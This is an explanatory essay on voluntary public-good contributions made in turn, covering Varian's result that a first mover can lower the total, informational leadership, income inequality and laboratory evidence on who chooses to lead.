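# Giving first in unequal groups: sequential contributions and leadership by example

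## What is a public good, and what changes when people contribute in turn?

In economics, a public good is something that benefits every member of a group, whoever paid for it. Street lighting is a standard example. If Bob pays for a lamp outside his house, his neighbour Sally can walk home by its light too, and he has no practical way to stop her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, economists usually require two properties: one person's use takes nothing away from anyone else's, and nobody can shut others out. Unlike a bag of rice, national defence and clean air have both properties.

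Many public goods depend on voluntary payments, and the people who pay often decide at different times. One member gives first, in view of the others, who then choose what to give. Economists call that member the first mover, or leader, and the others followers, though the leader has no authority over the followers. First movers are often richer than their followers, care more about the good, or know more about it. Economic theory gives opposite answers on whether giving first helps the group, depending on how followers react to the first contribution.

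### Free riding and best responses

Suppose the lamp costs 150 and each neighbour would pay up to 100 to have it. (The encyclopedia entry uses these figures for a radio station.) If they split the cost equally, each comes out 25 ahead. But if Sally pays, Bob gains 100 by not paying and only 25 by sharing the cost. If she doesn't pay, he stays at zero by not paying and loses 50 by buying the lamp alone. Either way, he does better to keep his money and hope that Sally buys the lamp, which economists call free riding. The same is true for Sally, so the lamp never goes up, although both wanted it at the shared price.

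A member's best response is the contribution that best serves their own interest, given what the others give. Bob's best response here is to give nothing, whatever Sally does. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which everyone is making a best response, so nobody could gain by changing their choice alone. When the lamp costs 150, the only equilibrium is for neither neighbour to pay, which shows that an equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it.

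The best response is not always to contribute nothing. If the price of the lamp falls to 80, a neighbour who pays alone ends up 20 ahead, which is better than having no lamp, though not paying is still better if the other one pays. Each neighbour's best response is therefore to pay only if the other doesn't. There are now two Nash equilibria, one in which Bob buys the lamp and one in which Sally does, and the definition of a Nash equilibrium doesn't determine which will occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* has a similar case, in which a person who would gladly leave the funding of a police force to millions of others might still join a local patrol if there were no police.

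According to the same entry, free riding is likely to become a problem when each member's benefit depends mainly on what others contribute, a member who contributes probably gives up more than they get back from that contribution, and one member's decision has little effect on what the others do. When members contribute in turn, the last condition can fail, because followers see the leader's decision and can react to it.

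### Deciding in turn

Contributions are simultaneous when everyone decides without seeing the others' choices, and sequential when some decide after seeing what others gave. The actual timing of the decisions matters little. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains, a firm may settle its marketing plan months before a rival does, but if neither knows the other's plan when it chooses, their choices are in effect simultaneous.

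A first mover who expects others to react has to work backward from their decisions, which game theorists call backward induction. If the lamp costs 80 and Bob decides first, in front of Sally, he starts by predicting her response. If he pays, she will keep her money and he will end up with 20. If he refuses, she will have to choose between 20 and nothing, so she will pay and he will end up with 100. Bob therefore refuses and Sally pays, whereas either neighbour might have ended up paying if they had chosen simultaneously.

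Announcing beforehand that she will never pay would protect Sally only if Bob believed her. He has little reason to, because once he has refused, she loses 20 by carrying out the threat. Backward induction rules out such threats. Theorists usually state predictions for sequential games as subgame perfect equilibria, which are sets of plans that remain best responses at every stage, including stages the players never reach.

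Going first does not always change the outcome. If the price goes back to 150, Sally will keep her money whether or not Bob has paid, so Bob keeps his. A leader can gain or lose by moving first only if the follower's choice depends on what the leader did. The rival theories both predict that followers react, but they differ on the direction.

Even then, a first move has to be visible, and the mover has to be unable to take it back. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay no more than $16,000. Merely saying so achieves little. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with an outsider and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying more would then leave him worse off than not buying, so a seller who knows about the bet can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet doesn't help the buyer if the seller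 hasn't heard of it, or can find the outsider and pay for the buyer's release. Schelling also noted that when the two sides bargain by letter, each may sign a binding offer before the other's arrives, and then there is no sale.

Donors cannot easily recover money they have given, so a large first gift commits its giver almost automatically. A small first gift is a much weaker commitment because the donor can usually add to it later, and a follower who expects more may wait. The model in *Sequential Provision of Public Goods* (Varian, 1990) rules out this problem by assuming that each contributor has only one turn. Outside the model, a leader who hopes to profit from giving little needs some way to show that the small gift is final.

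### How followers react

Two people's contributions are strategic substitutes if more effort by one makes the other's effort less worthwhile. The cheap lamp is an example, because once one neighbour has bought it, the other has no reason to. Contributions are strategic complements if more effort by one person makes the other's effort more worthwhile. That could happen on a long dark road, where one lit stretch is of little use until the neighbours light the rest.

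Economists call it crowding out when one member gives less because another gives more. Crowding out is complete if each extra dollar from one member reduces the other's giving by a dollar, leaving the total unchanged. Most of the field research reviewed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on public goods found little or no crowding out. In two studies of public radio, a dollar of government spending reduced private giving by only 12 to 19 cents. People may well respond differently to a fellow donor than to a government, but these figures are evidence against the idea that donors look only at the total.

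Motives matter as much as the nature of the good. A person who cares only that the street is lit has no reason to contribute once somebody else has lit it, but someone who cares about doing a fair share may feel obliged to give once others have given. Experimenters call the second kind of person a conditional cooperator, someone who contributes if others do, even when keeping the money would pay better. Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009) note in *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods* that numerous experiments have found many such people. Because a first contribution gives them a reason to give, conditional cooperation makes contributions complements even when the material payoffs do not. It also makes it harder to get someone to start. The social theorist Jon Elster, whom the encyclopedia entry quotes, describes people who join in only after seeing others cooperate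 and would never go first. A group made up entirely of them could wait a long time for a first contribution.

### The standard laboratory game

Most experiments on these questions use some version of one simple game. In the encyclopedia's example, ten people receive €10 each. Each of them decides how much to keep and how much to put into a shared account, and the experimenter doubles the account and divides it equally among the ten. (Many laboratories use tokens instead of euros and pay out in cash at the end.) The money that a player starts with is the endowment. What the player gains from each unit that anyone contributes is the return from the public good, which here is 2/10, or 20 cents per euro. If a player gives *g* and the whole group gives *G*, that player takes home

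10 − *g* + 0.2*G* euros.

If all ten players give everything, each leaves with €20. If nobody gives anything, each leaves with €10. If nine give everything and one gives nothing, the one who gives nothing does best, with €28. Each euro a player contributes returns only 20 cents to that player, no matter how much that player or the others give, so a selfish player gives nothing. Real players do give. Their total contributions typically lie between 40% and 60% of the best outcome for the group, then decline as people repeat the game, though never to zero. If some players are conditional cooperators, that would explain the decline, since they start out hopeful and cut back when they find others giving less.

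In Varian's theory, by contrast, each additional unit of the public good is worth less than the one before, much as a tenth street lamp adds less than the first. Each person therefore has a standalone contribution, the amount he or she would give if no one else gave. A selfish follower tops up the leader's contribution to the follower's own standalone amount, or gives nothing if the leader has already reached it.

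Gächter and colleagues built a laboratory game on this pattern, and its payoffs show the mechanism in numbers. Two players have 17 tokens each. A token kept is worth 50 points. A player who gives *g* tokens, in a pair that gives *G* altogether, earns

50(17 − *g*) + *t*(68*G* − *G*²) points,

before rounding. In one version of the game *t* is 1.32 for one player and 0.89 for the other. For the player with the higher figure, the first token in the shared account brings back about 88 points, the fifteenth about 51 and the sixteenth about 49. Since a kept token brings 50, that player would stop at fifteen. The other player would stop at six. The table compares selfish followers in the two games, taking the higher-return player as the follower in the game with falling returns.

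| Leader gives | Followers give, standard game | Total | Follower gives, Gächter and colleagues' game | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 15 |

In the standard game, a leader's gift does not change what selfish followers give, so each token from the leader adds one token to the total. In the game with falling returns, a selfish follower gives one token less for each token the leader adds. Crowding out is therefore complete, and the leader's gift only saves the follower tokens. If followers in the standard game give more after a generous leader, selfishness cannot explain it. But the result does not test Varian's argument either, because a selfish follower in that game already gives nothing and so cannot give less.

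### Three ways to be unequal

One member of a group can be better placed than the others in several ways. Sally might have more money than Bob, which is inequality in endowment. She might walk home late every night while he stays in, so the same street lamp benefits her more, which is inequality in return from the public good. Or she might know that there have been three burglaries on the street this month and Bob might not, which is inequality in information. Outside the laboratory, these inequalities tend to occur together. A rich donor who gives first to a hospital may also use it more and know its accounts better, so a researcher who sees other gifts follow cannot easily tell which advantage led the others to give.

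Unequal endowments and unequal returns have different effects in theory. In the standard game, a selfish player's best response is still to give nothing if one player's endowment is doubled or if returns differ moderately. In Yu and Kocher (2020), for example, two members of each group of four gained more than the others from the shared account, but giving nothing still paid best for all four. In the game with falling returns, by contrast, the difference in returns is the reason one player would give fifteen tokens alone and another would give six.

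When information is unequal, an informed leader's contribution can change followers' beliefs about whether the good is worth paying for. Followers can treat the contribution as a signal, a costly act from which others can infer what the actor knows. In the setting that Potters et al. (2005) studied, theory predicts that uninformed donors will copy the informed donor who gives first, and that the first donor, expecting this, will give when giving is efficient. The leader may have good reason to exaggerate, since more effort from followers benefits the leader too. *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership* (Hermalin, 1998) set out to explain why rational followers should nevertheless believe such a leader.

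Varian predicts that letting one member commit first will never raise total contributions and may lower them, because the first mover can give little and leave most of the contributing to the followers. Hermalin predicts that a leader who knows more than the followers can get them to do more by visibly contributing first, because the leader's sacrifice is evidence that the project is worthwhile.

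## Why can letting one contributor move first lower the total?

Varian worked out when a leader will give little and leave the rest to the follower, and what the group loses as a result. He first considered two people with tastes of a simple form, then two people with almost any tastes.

In the simple version, each person divides their money between private spending and the public good. If person *i* has wealth *wᵢ* and gives *gᵢ*, and the two of them give *G* altogether, that person's payoff is

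*uᵢ*(*G*) + *wᵢ* − *gᵢ*.

The benefit *uᵢ* rises with *G*, but at a falling rate. Private spending adds to a person's payoff one for one, so a richer person doesn't want more of the public good than a poorer one with the same tastes, provided both can afford what they want. With these preferences, which economists call quasilinear, the two contributors can differ only in how much they care about the good.

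Suppose Bob and Sally can now spend any amount on street lighting, where before they could only buy a single lamp. Sally walks home late and gets a benefit of 3 ln *G*. Bob gets 2 ln *G*. All amounts are in hundreds of dollars, and ln is the natural logarithm, which keeps rising but ever more slowly. (It also falls without limit as *G* approaches zero, so neither neighbour would leave the street completely dark. Some payoffs below are negative for the same reason, and only the differences between them matter. They leave out each person's initial wealth.)

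One more unit of lighting is worth about 3/*G* to Sally and 2/*G* to Bob, and it costs the buyer 1. Alone, Sally would therefore buy 3 units and Bob would buy 2. These amounts are their standalone contributions, and Varian defines the person with the larger one as liking the good more.

### Contributing at the same time

Bob gives just enough to bring the total to 2, and Sally gives just enough to bring it to 3. Both rules hold only when Sally gives 3 and Bob gives nothing. At any total below 3, Sally would want to add more. At a total of 3, the last unit is worth only about two-thirds of what it would cost Bob, so he would withdraw any money he had put in.

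Sally would much rather that Bob gave 2 and she gave nothing, but that can't be an equilibrium when they decide at the same time. If Bob gave 2, Sally would gain by adding a third unit, which is worth about 1.22 to her and costs 1. Bob can work this out, and he has no reason to give 2 when Sally will buy the lighting anyway.

### Contributing in turn

If Sally goes first, can give only once, and gives nothing, Bob knows that she can't give later, so his best response is to pay for 2 units himself. The table shows the outcome of each gift she could make.

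| Sally gives first | Bob adds | Total | Sally's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2.08 | −0.61 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.08 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.08 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.30 | 2.20 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.16 | 2.77 |

Until Sally has given 2, each unit she gives crowds out a unit from Bob, so her payoff falls by what she spends. Above 2, Bob gives nothing and her money adds to the total. Her payoff then rises until she gives 3 and falls after that. A leader therefore has only two sensible options, which are to give nothing or to fund the whole total at her own standalone amount. Sally does far better by giving nothing, and the total falls from 3 to 2.

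The order affects the total only because Sally is keener on the good than Bob. If Bob goes first, he gives nothing, Sally pays for 3 units, and the total is the same as when they decide at the same time. Bob could already ride free on Sally in the simultaneous game, so moving first gives him no new advantage. If they were equally keen, the leader would give nothing and the follower would pay for everything, but the total would still be the same. Varian therefore advises anyone who wants the larger amount to let the person who likes the good least move first.

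Even the larger amount is too small. The neighbours' combined benefit is 5 ln *G*, so the sum of their payoffs is greatest when they buy 5 units. It comes to about 3.05 there, against 2.49 when Sally buys 3 and 1.47 when Bob buys 2. Free riding has already cost the group 2 units of lighting before anyone moves first, and a keen leader costs it another. (Varian also showed that the two can reach the efficient amount if each subsidizes the other's contributions.)

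### When a keen leader pays after all

Sally might care so much about lighting that Bob's 2 units would not satisfy her. To find the point at which she pays, let the leader's benefit be *a* ln *G* and the follower's *b* ln *G*, with *a* larger than *b*. A leader who pays for everything gives *a* and ends up with *a* ln *a* − *a*. One who gives nothing gets the follower's *b* units for free, which is worth *a* ln *b*. Paying is better if

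*a* ln *a* − *a* > *a* ln *b*.

Dividing both sides by *a* and rearranging gives ln(*a*/*b*) > 1, or *a*/*b* > *e*. The leader contributes only if she values the good more than *e* (about 2.72) times as much as the follower does. Sally's ratio is 1.5, so she contributes nothing. If Bob's benefit stayed at 2 ln *G*, she would contribute only if hers exceeded about 5.44 ln *G*. At 6 ln *G*, she would give 6 units for a payoff of 4.75, rather than rely on Bob's 2 units for a payoff of 4.16.

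The loss to the group grows as the leader becomes keener, until she reaches a threshold past which it disappears. If Sally's benefit were 5 ln *G*, she would still give nothing, and the total would fall from 5 to 2. Just short of the threshold, letting her move first cuts the total by about 63% compared with simultaneous giving. The loss is largest when the leader is much keener than the follower, but not so keen that she would rather give than settle for the follower's amount.

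The figure of 2.72 applies only to logarithmic benefits, but other benefit functions produce the same switch. In the laboratory game of Gächter and colleagues, a keen leader earns 1,340 points if she relies on the other player's 6 tokens and 1,150 if she contributes 15 herself, so a selfish leader gives nothing and the total falls from 15 to 6. In another version of the game, the less keen player would contribute at most 2 tokens because he gets so little from the shared account. Relying on those would earn the keen leader only about 1,025 points, so she gives 15 whether or not she goes first.

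### The general theorem

Quasilinear preferences produce extreme outcomes, in which one person pays for the entire public good. They also rule out people wanting more of the public good when they have more money. Varian's general theorem has neither restriction. It assumes only that each person's payoff depends smoothly on the total and on their own private spending, with diminishing returns, and that both are normal goods, meaning that a richer person would want more of each.

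To a follower, the leader's gift is like extra wealth that has already gone to the public good. A follower with $100 who sees a gift of $20 can choose among the same combinations as someone with $120, except that he can't take back the leader's $20. Since private consumption and the public good are both normal goods, he wants to spend some of the extra $20 on each. He therefore reduces his own gift by less than $20, so crowding out is only partial and the total rises whenever the leader gives more.

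Varian shows that the leader never gives more than she would in the simultaneous game. Suppose two contributors would both give something if they gave simultaneously. The leader's last dollar is then worth exactly a dollar to her, because otherwise she would have given more or less. Now suppose she goes first and gives a dollar less. If the follower replaces 40 cents of it, the leader saves a dollar and loses only 60 cents' worth of the good, so she gains by cutting back.

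The remaining possibility is that the leader would do better still with a much larger gift. If she gave one, the follower would respond by giving the same as in the simultaneous game or less. If she prefers the larger gift even when he cuts back, she would prefer it at least as strongly if his gift stayed the same. But his gift was fixed in the simultaneous game, and she chose not to give the larger amount. When she moves first, she therefore gives the same as before or less. Because the total rises and falls with her gift, it is also the same or less.

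An example with two identical people shows how the general case differs from that of Bob and Sally. Each has $100 and wants the public good to equal 60% of the sum of their own money and the other's gift. (The payoff is 0.6 ln *G* + 0.4 ln *x*, where *x* is private spending.) If they decide at the same time, each gives about $43, for a total of $86. If they move in sequence, the leader gives $20 and the follower $52, for a total of $72. The total falls by a sixth, even though both still contribute and neither is keener than the other. With quasilinear preferences, moving in sequence lowers the total only if the keener person leads, but this doesn't hold in general.

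### Who would pay to go first?

Both neighbours benefit from moving first, and Varian found that if they bid for the right to do so, the one who cares less about the good wins.

Sally's top bid is the difference between her payoff as leader and her payoff as follower. As leader she gets 2 units free, worth 3 ln 2, or about 2.08. As follower she pays for 3 units because Bob gives nothing, which leaves her with about 0.30. She would therefore bid up to 1.78. Bob gets 3 units free if he leads, worth about 2.20, and ends up at −0.61 if he follows, so he would bid up to 2.81. Each is bidding to free-ride on the other, and Bob gains more units by doing so because Sally buys more as follower than he does.

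The result doesn't depend on these numbers. Bob's bid always exceeds his standalone contribution, because winning saves him that payment and also gets him the extra lighting that Sally buys. Sally's bid is always below Bob's standalone contribution, because winning saves her 3 but loses her the third unit of lighting, which she values at more than its cost. So an auction puts the less keen person first, which gives the group the larger total. Varian's calculation applies only when Sally is not keen enough to pay as leader, since otherwise the order makes no difference to anyone.

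Neighbours usually choose when to commit themselves rather than auctioning the first move, and the rules for choosing can change the outcome. Suppose each first chooses whether to decide early or late, and both learn the other's choice before giving anything. Bob gets 2.20 if he decides early, whatever Sally does, but −0.61 if he decides late and she decides early. He therefore has good reason to decide early, in which case the total is 3. In *Endogenous Move Structure and Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, Nosenzo and Sefton (2009) found that theory predicts a favourable order under rules of this kind, but a harmful one if commitment works differently. In laboratory tests of both games, Nosenzo and Sefton (2010) found that players avoided the harmful order and tended to delay contributing.

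### A leader who is unsure about the follower

So far Sally has known exactly how much Bob would give on his own. If she has to guess, her gift can turn out to be wasted in a new way: she might pay for lighting that Bob would have bought. Another unit from her raises the total only if Bob's standalone contribution is below what she has already given. Write *F*(*g*) for the probability of that when her gift is *g*. The expected gain from giving slightly more is then

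*u*₁′(*g*) × *F*(*g*) − 1,

where *u*₁′(*g*) is the value to her of one more unit. At her standalone amount that value is exactly 1, so any chance that Bob would give more than she would makes the expression negative. She gives less than her standalone amount.

Suppose Bob's standalone contribution is either 0.5 or 3.5. If it is 0.5, Sally values the public good six times as much as he does, and she would give 3 if she knew this. If she knows only that there is a four-in-five chance that it is 0.5, she gives 2.4, and at even odds she gives 1.5. This illustrates Varian's result that uncertainty about the follower lowers the first gift.

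In the original example, Sally knew that Bob would give 2, so she gave nothing, though she would have paid for everything if they had decided at the same time. If Bob's standalone contribution is instead equally likely to be high or low, but still averages 2, she gives 1.5, because giving nothing could leave her with only half a unit of light. The expected total when she moves first rises from 2 to 2.5. This is still below the expected total of about 3.06 when they decide at the same time, but the gap is smaller than under certainty.

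Sequential contributions can instead raise the expected total above what simultaneous contributions would produce when contributors do not know each other's valuations. Bag and Roy (2008) show in *On Sequential and Simultaneous Contributions under Incomplete Information* that this happens under certain conditions when valuations are private and independent, even if preferences are still quasilinear and people care only about the total. This is a serious qualification because real contributors seldom know each other's valuations, and the increase requires neither generosity nor any special technology.

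Shi, Fabrizi and Lippert (2025), in *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good*, considered a fundraiser who can reveal each gift as it arrives or keep it secret. Secrecy is better at discouraging free riding by people who place a low value on the good, while disclosure is better at discouraging it by people who value the good highly. A fundraiser who wants the largest total should therefore disclose gifts when high valuations are common or far above the low ones, and otherwise keep them secret. Varian proved that contributing in turn never raises the total when people know each other's tastes, but his result doesn't extend to cases where they don't.

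### What the prediction depends on

Besides known benefits, Varian's argument needs a first move that binds, selfish players, a single round, and contributions that substitute for one another.

The assumption that the first move is binding is the easiest to doubt. In *The informational value of sequential fundraising*, Vesterlund (2002) let the first donor add to her gift when the second donor gives, and found that the total returns to the simultaneous amount. In the example, Sally gives nothing at first, but Bob knows that she wants 3 units and can still buy them. He gives nothing either, and she pays for all 3. Vesterlund also points out that a charity trying to raise as much as possible would hardly refuse a second gift from its first donor. This objection seems right for ordinary fundraising, and it implies that the order of giving has no effect on the total.

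It has less force when the first mover has used up the means of contributing later. People who reach 70 having spent everything they earned can no longer save for retirement. Suppose an older generation can save for retirement or spend freely, and a younger generation then decides whether to support it. The comfort of the old is a public good for the two generations because both care about it, although the old care more. The young leave the old to support themselves if they have savings, but would rather support them than watch them starve if they have none. The old can predict this, so they spend freely. Like Sally, they care more but move first and leave the other party to contribute.

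Economists call this problem the Samaritan's dilemma, after a 1975 essay by James Buchanan. According to a ProMarket article on the essay, Buchanan's Samaritan helps a person who takes the money and doesn't work. Refusing to help would give that person a reason to work, but the Samaritan would have to watch him go hungry in the meantime, and Buchanan thought most people were too soft to do that. *Altruism and Time Consistency* (Lindbeck and Weibull, 1988) analysed how one party can free ride on another's concern, and suggested that compulsory social security might reduce the problem. In Varian's terms, compulsory saving stops the first mover from giving zero.

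Selfishness matters because the leader's advantage depends on the follower going along with being exploited. Suppose Bob resents Sally's refusal and buys 1 unit of lighting instead of 2. This lowers his payoff by 0.39 and Sally's by 2.08, to zero. She would have done better to buy 3 units at the start. A follower willing to give up a fairly small amount to punish a stingy leader can therefore make the strategy unprofitable, provided the leader expects it. Gächter and colleagues gave this as one reason to doubt that Varian's predictions would hold in a laboratory. Leaders may also be unwilling to exploit their position.

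Bob also cannot retaliate, because the neighbours contribute only once. If they paid for lighting every year, Bob could respond to Sally's refusal this year by refusing next year, and she would have to weigh the money she saves now against what she might lose later. Varian allows the leader to be unsure of the follower's tastes but assumes that the follower knows what the good is worth to him. That assumption excludes a different kind of ignorance from the one Bag and Roy studied. When Sally gives nothing, Bob learns how much is left to pay for but nothing about whether the lighting is worth having.

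The theorem also depends on the follower giving less when the leader gives more. In Varian's model he does, because he cares only about the total and a dollar from either person buys the same amount. Vesterlund cites work by Romano and Yildirim in which followers also care about their own giving, enough that they give more when the leader does. If the leader then cuts her gift by a dollar, the total falls by more than a dollar. By the same reasoning that proved she would give less, she now has a reason to give more, and moving first can raise the total.

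## How does the answer change when one contributor is richer?

Bob's and Sally's incomes played no part in the last section. Sally gave nothing as leader because she did better by relying on Bob's 2 units than by paying for 3 herself, and this would have been true however rich she was. With quasilinear preferences, wealth is a constant that no choice affects, so Varian dropped it from the calculation.

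That is a large omission if the people who give first tend to be rich. A different payoff brings wealth back:

ln *x* + ln *G*,

where *x* is what a person spends privately. One more unit of private spending is now worth 1/*x*, so someone who spends 0.8 on herself misses it only a quarter as much as someone who spends 0.2. Giving is easier for the rich. Suppose that Bob and Sally both have this payoff, so that they no longer differ in taste, and that their incomes sum to 1. Every amount below is then a share of what they have between them. Sally leads and has *m*, and Bob has 1 − *m*.

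### From the follower's response to the total

Once Sally has given *g*, Bob chooses his own gift *b* to make ln(1 − *m* − *b*) + ln(*g* + *b*) as large as possible. He stops where another dollar is worth the same to him in either use, which happens when his private spending equals the total. Setting 1 − *m* − *b* equal to *g* + *b* gives

*b* = (1 − *m* − *g*)/2,

or half of what is left when he subtracts her gift from his income. If her gift is larger than his income, he gives nothing. Each dollar from Sally therefore takes 50 cents off Bob's gift, where in the quasilinear example it took off a whole dollar.

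If they give at the same time, Sally follows the same rule and gives half the difference between her income and Bob's gift. Each then has private spending equal to their total giving. These three equal amounts add up to their joint income, so total giving is one third of it. This holds when both give, which they do if Sally's share of the joint income is between one third and two thirds. Outside that range, the richer neighbour gives half of his or her income and the poorer one gives nothing.

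When Sally goes first, she knows that the total will be (1 − *m* + *g*)/2 if Bob gives anything. Her best gift in that case is *m* − 0.5, or nothing if she has half the income or less. If she has more than half, she keeps 0.5 and gives the rest, and Bob brings the total up to 0.25. Her alternative is to give so much that Bob gives nothing, in which case her best gift is half her income. The table shows which option she chooses at five income shares.

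| Leader's share of income | Leader gives | Follower gives | Total, in turn | Total, at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

(The efficient total is 0.5 at every division of income, so even the best row falls short.)

A leader with less than a third of the income does no harm, because she would give nothing in either order. The loss is 10% when she has 0.4 of the income and 25% when she has half. It approaches 30% when her share is a little above 0.7, then disappears because a leader that rich would rather pay for everything herself. The loss is therefore largest when the leader is clearly richer than the follower but not dominant. Keenness had a similar effect in the quasilinear example, where the loss grew with Sally's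 enthusiasm until she was willing to pay alone.

Just as Varian advises letting the less keen person go first, it can help to let the poorer person go first. If one neighbour has 0.7 and the other 0.3, they give 0.25 in total when the richer one leads and 0.35 when the poorer one does. A fundraiser who could set the order would therefore put the rich donor last, provided the donors are selfish and know each other's means.

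### When a rich leader pays for everything

Because ln *x* + ln *G* is the logarithm of *x* × *G*, Sally can compare her options by multiplying her private spending by the total spent on lighting. If she shares the cost with Bob, she keeps 0.5 and the total is 0.25, so the product is 0.125 whatever her income (provided she has at least half). If she pays alone, she spends half her income on herself and half on lighting, so the product is *m*²/4. This is larger than 0.125 when *m*² exceeds 0.5, so she switches to paying alone when her share of income is about 0.71, which makes her 2.4 times as rich as Bob. At 0.7 she still narrowly prefers to share, by 0.125 to 0.1225.

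*Sequential contributions to public goods* (Kerschbamer and Puppe, 2001) works through the same example and finds the same switching point, 0.71. *Endogenous Timing and Income Inequality in the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (Itaya, Mizushima and Kurosaka, 2018) lets the two people put different weights on the public good, and its formula implies a switching point of 0.75 when both weights are 1. That figure is too high, because Sally would stop sharing the cost at 0.71, before Bob's gift, 0.75 − *m*, shrank to zero. At a share of 0.72, for example, the formula has Sally giving 0.22 and Bob 0.03, which gives her a payoff of 0.125, but she could get about 0.130 by giving 0.36 alone.

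At that share the total jumps from 0.25 to about 0.35. Kerschbamer and Puppe explain the jump by what an extra unit of the public good costs the leader. While Bob is still giving, he withdraws 50 cents for each dollar Sally adds, so she has to spend two dollars to raise the total by one. Once he has stopped, each dollar she adds raises the total by a dollar. The price of the public good halves for her at that point, so if she were willing to give enough to reach it at the higher price, she would want to give well beyond it at the lower one. Bob therefore never makes a tiny gift alongside hers. In the example he gives either nothing or at least 0.04, and they proved that some such minimum exists whenever private spending and the public good are both normal goods.

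The even split between private spending and the public good is arbitrary, but changing it moves Sally's switch point of 0.71 only a little. If both neighbours wanted to put a third of their money into the public good when giving alone, she would switch at about 0.69, and if they wanted to put in 60%, at about 0.74.

### Moving money between the two

The total stays at 0.25 as the share rises from 0.5 to 0.71, which suggests that redistributing income within that range makes no difference. Economists already knew that small transfers don't change the total when people give simultaneously, and Varian proved that the same holds when they give in turn. Suppose Sally has 0.6 and gives 0.10, and a tax then moves 0.05 from her to Bob. She gives 0.05 less and he gives 0.05 more, so the total is still 0.25 and each of them spends as much privately as before.

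Kerschbamer and Puppe found an exception to Varian's result. His proof assumes that both people still give after the transfer. This holds if money moves from the leader to the follower and the amount is no larger than the leader's gift, but it can fail in the other direction. Suppose Sally, the leader, has 0.7 and Bob, who has 0.3, gives 0.05. If 0.02 moves from Bob to Sally, the total would stay at 0.25 if he cut his gift to 0.03 and she gave 0.02 more. But with 0.72, Sally prefers to pay alone, and the total rises to 0.36.

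Bob gains a good deal from this. He has lost 0.02 of income but no longer gives 0.05, so he spends 0.28 privately instead of 0.25, and he has more light as well. Sally gains too, since she could have kept sharing the cost and chose not to. A selfish follower might therefore give money to someone richer. *Stackelberg leadership and transfers in private provision of public goods* (Konrad, Buchholz and Lommerud, 1997) had already shown that a follower can have this incentive even when neither person is better at providing the good, and that the leader is willing to accept the money if the two then give without cooperating. The leader will refuse it, if she can, when they are going to bargain over a joint plan and the sequential outcome is what each gets if the talks fail. In the example, Sally would refuse because the transfer makes failed talks much less painful for Bob and changes little for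 her.

These gifts to the rich are a curiosity because they require a leader who is already close to the switch. The neutral range matters more in practice, because a government that taxes a rich leader to help a poorer follower may change who pays for the public good but not how much of it there is.

### Who would choose to lead?

In this example Sally has always led, whatever her income. If the neighbours instead choose beforehand whether to give early or late, the harmful order may never arise. The next table assumes a 60–40 split of income and shows each person's private spending multiplied by the total, so higher numbers are better.

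| Order | Total | Richer neighbour | Poorer neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at once | 0.33 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Richer leads | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| Poorer leads | 0.30 | 0.090 | 0.120 |

Each contributor does best by leading and worst by following, so both choose to give early. As a result, they give at the same time, and their contributions total 0.33.

Itaya and colleagues worked this out for every division of income. When incomes are similar, both people want to lead, so neither does. When incomes are moderately unequal, the poorer person wants to lead and the richer one, expecting this, does equally well giving early or late. At 70–30, for example, the richer neighbour pays 0.35 alone in either case. When incomes are very unequal, the richer person pays for everything in any order, and neither person cares about timing. Correcting the switching point narrows the middle range but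 doesn't remove it. Itaya and colleagues don't expect a richer leader to lower the total in any of these cases. Basso, Jara-Moroni and Zúñiga-Leyton (2025), in *The Role of Endogenous Timing in Public Goods Provision*, reach a similar conclusion for people who differ in how much they value the good. Both people are so averse to following that they give at the same time, which raises the total.

The prediction requires each player to work out what both would give in every order, and to realize that the other is doing the same. To test whether people reason this way, Itaya and colleagues recruited 110 students, mostly first-years, at Hokkaido University in Japan. In each of ten rounds, the computer paired every student with a new partner and divided ten tokens between the two at random, so one might get nine tokens and the other only one. Each then chose to lead or to follow. If both made the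 same choice, they contributed at the same time. Otherwise, the follower saw the leader's contribution before deciding how much to give. A player who kept *x* tokens in a pair that contributed *G* earned an amount proportional to *x* × *G*^0.9, which is very close to the payoff in the example. The experimenters paid each student for one round picked at random, plus 500 yen for turning up.

The students did not choose their timing as the theory predicts. Both members of a pair should have chosen to lead when their endowments were similar, but they did so in only 20% of those pairs, compared with 29% of the more unequal pairs and the 25% expected from coin tosses. Students with few tokens tended to choose to lead, and students with more tokens chose to follow more often, except that those with nine of the ten tokens tended to lead. In theory, the order of contributions makes no difference at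 that extreme.

The incentives explain part of this better than the headline result suggests. In the 60–40 example, the poorer neighbour nearly doubles her score by leading instead of following, while the richer one improves his by about 40%, so the poorer player has more to lose by following. At 70–30, the richer one loses nothing by following a poorer partner who leads. It is harder to explain why students with five or six tokens were so willing to follow. Itaya and colleagues suspect that these students disliked committing themselves without knowing what their partner would do. Women chose to lead somewhat less often than men, which the researchers link to risk aversion, but the statistical evidence for that difference is weak. Students who had led in one round were also more likely to lead in the next, apparently more from habit than calculation.

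Once the order was settled, the theory did much better, and average contributions were close to the predicted amounts across the full range of endowments. Pairs who gave at the same time contributed 3.47 tokens on average and pairs who gave in turn contributed 3.31, a small but statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.015).

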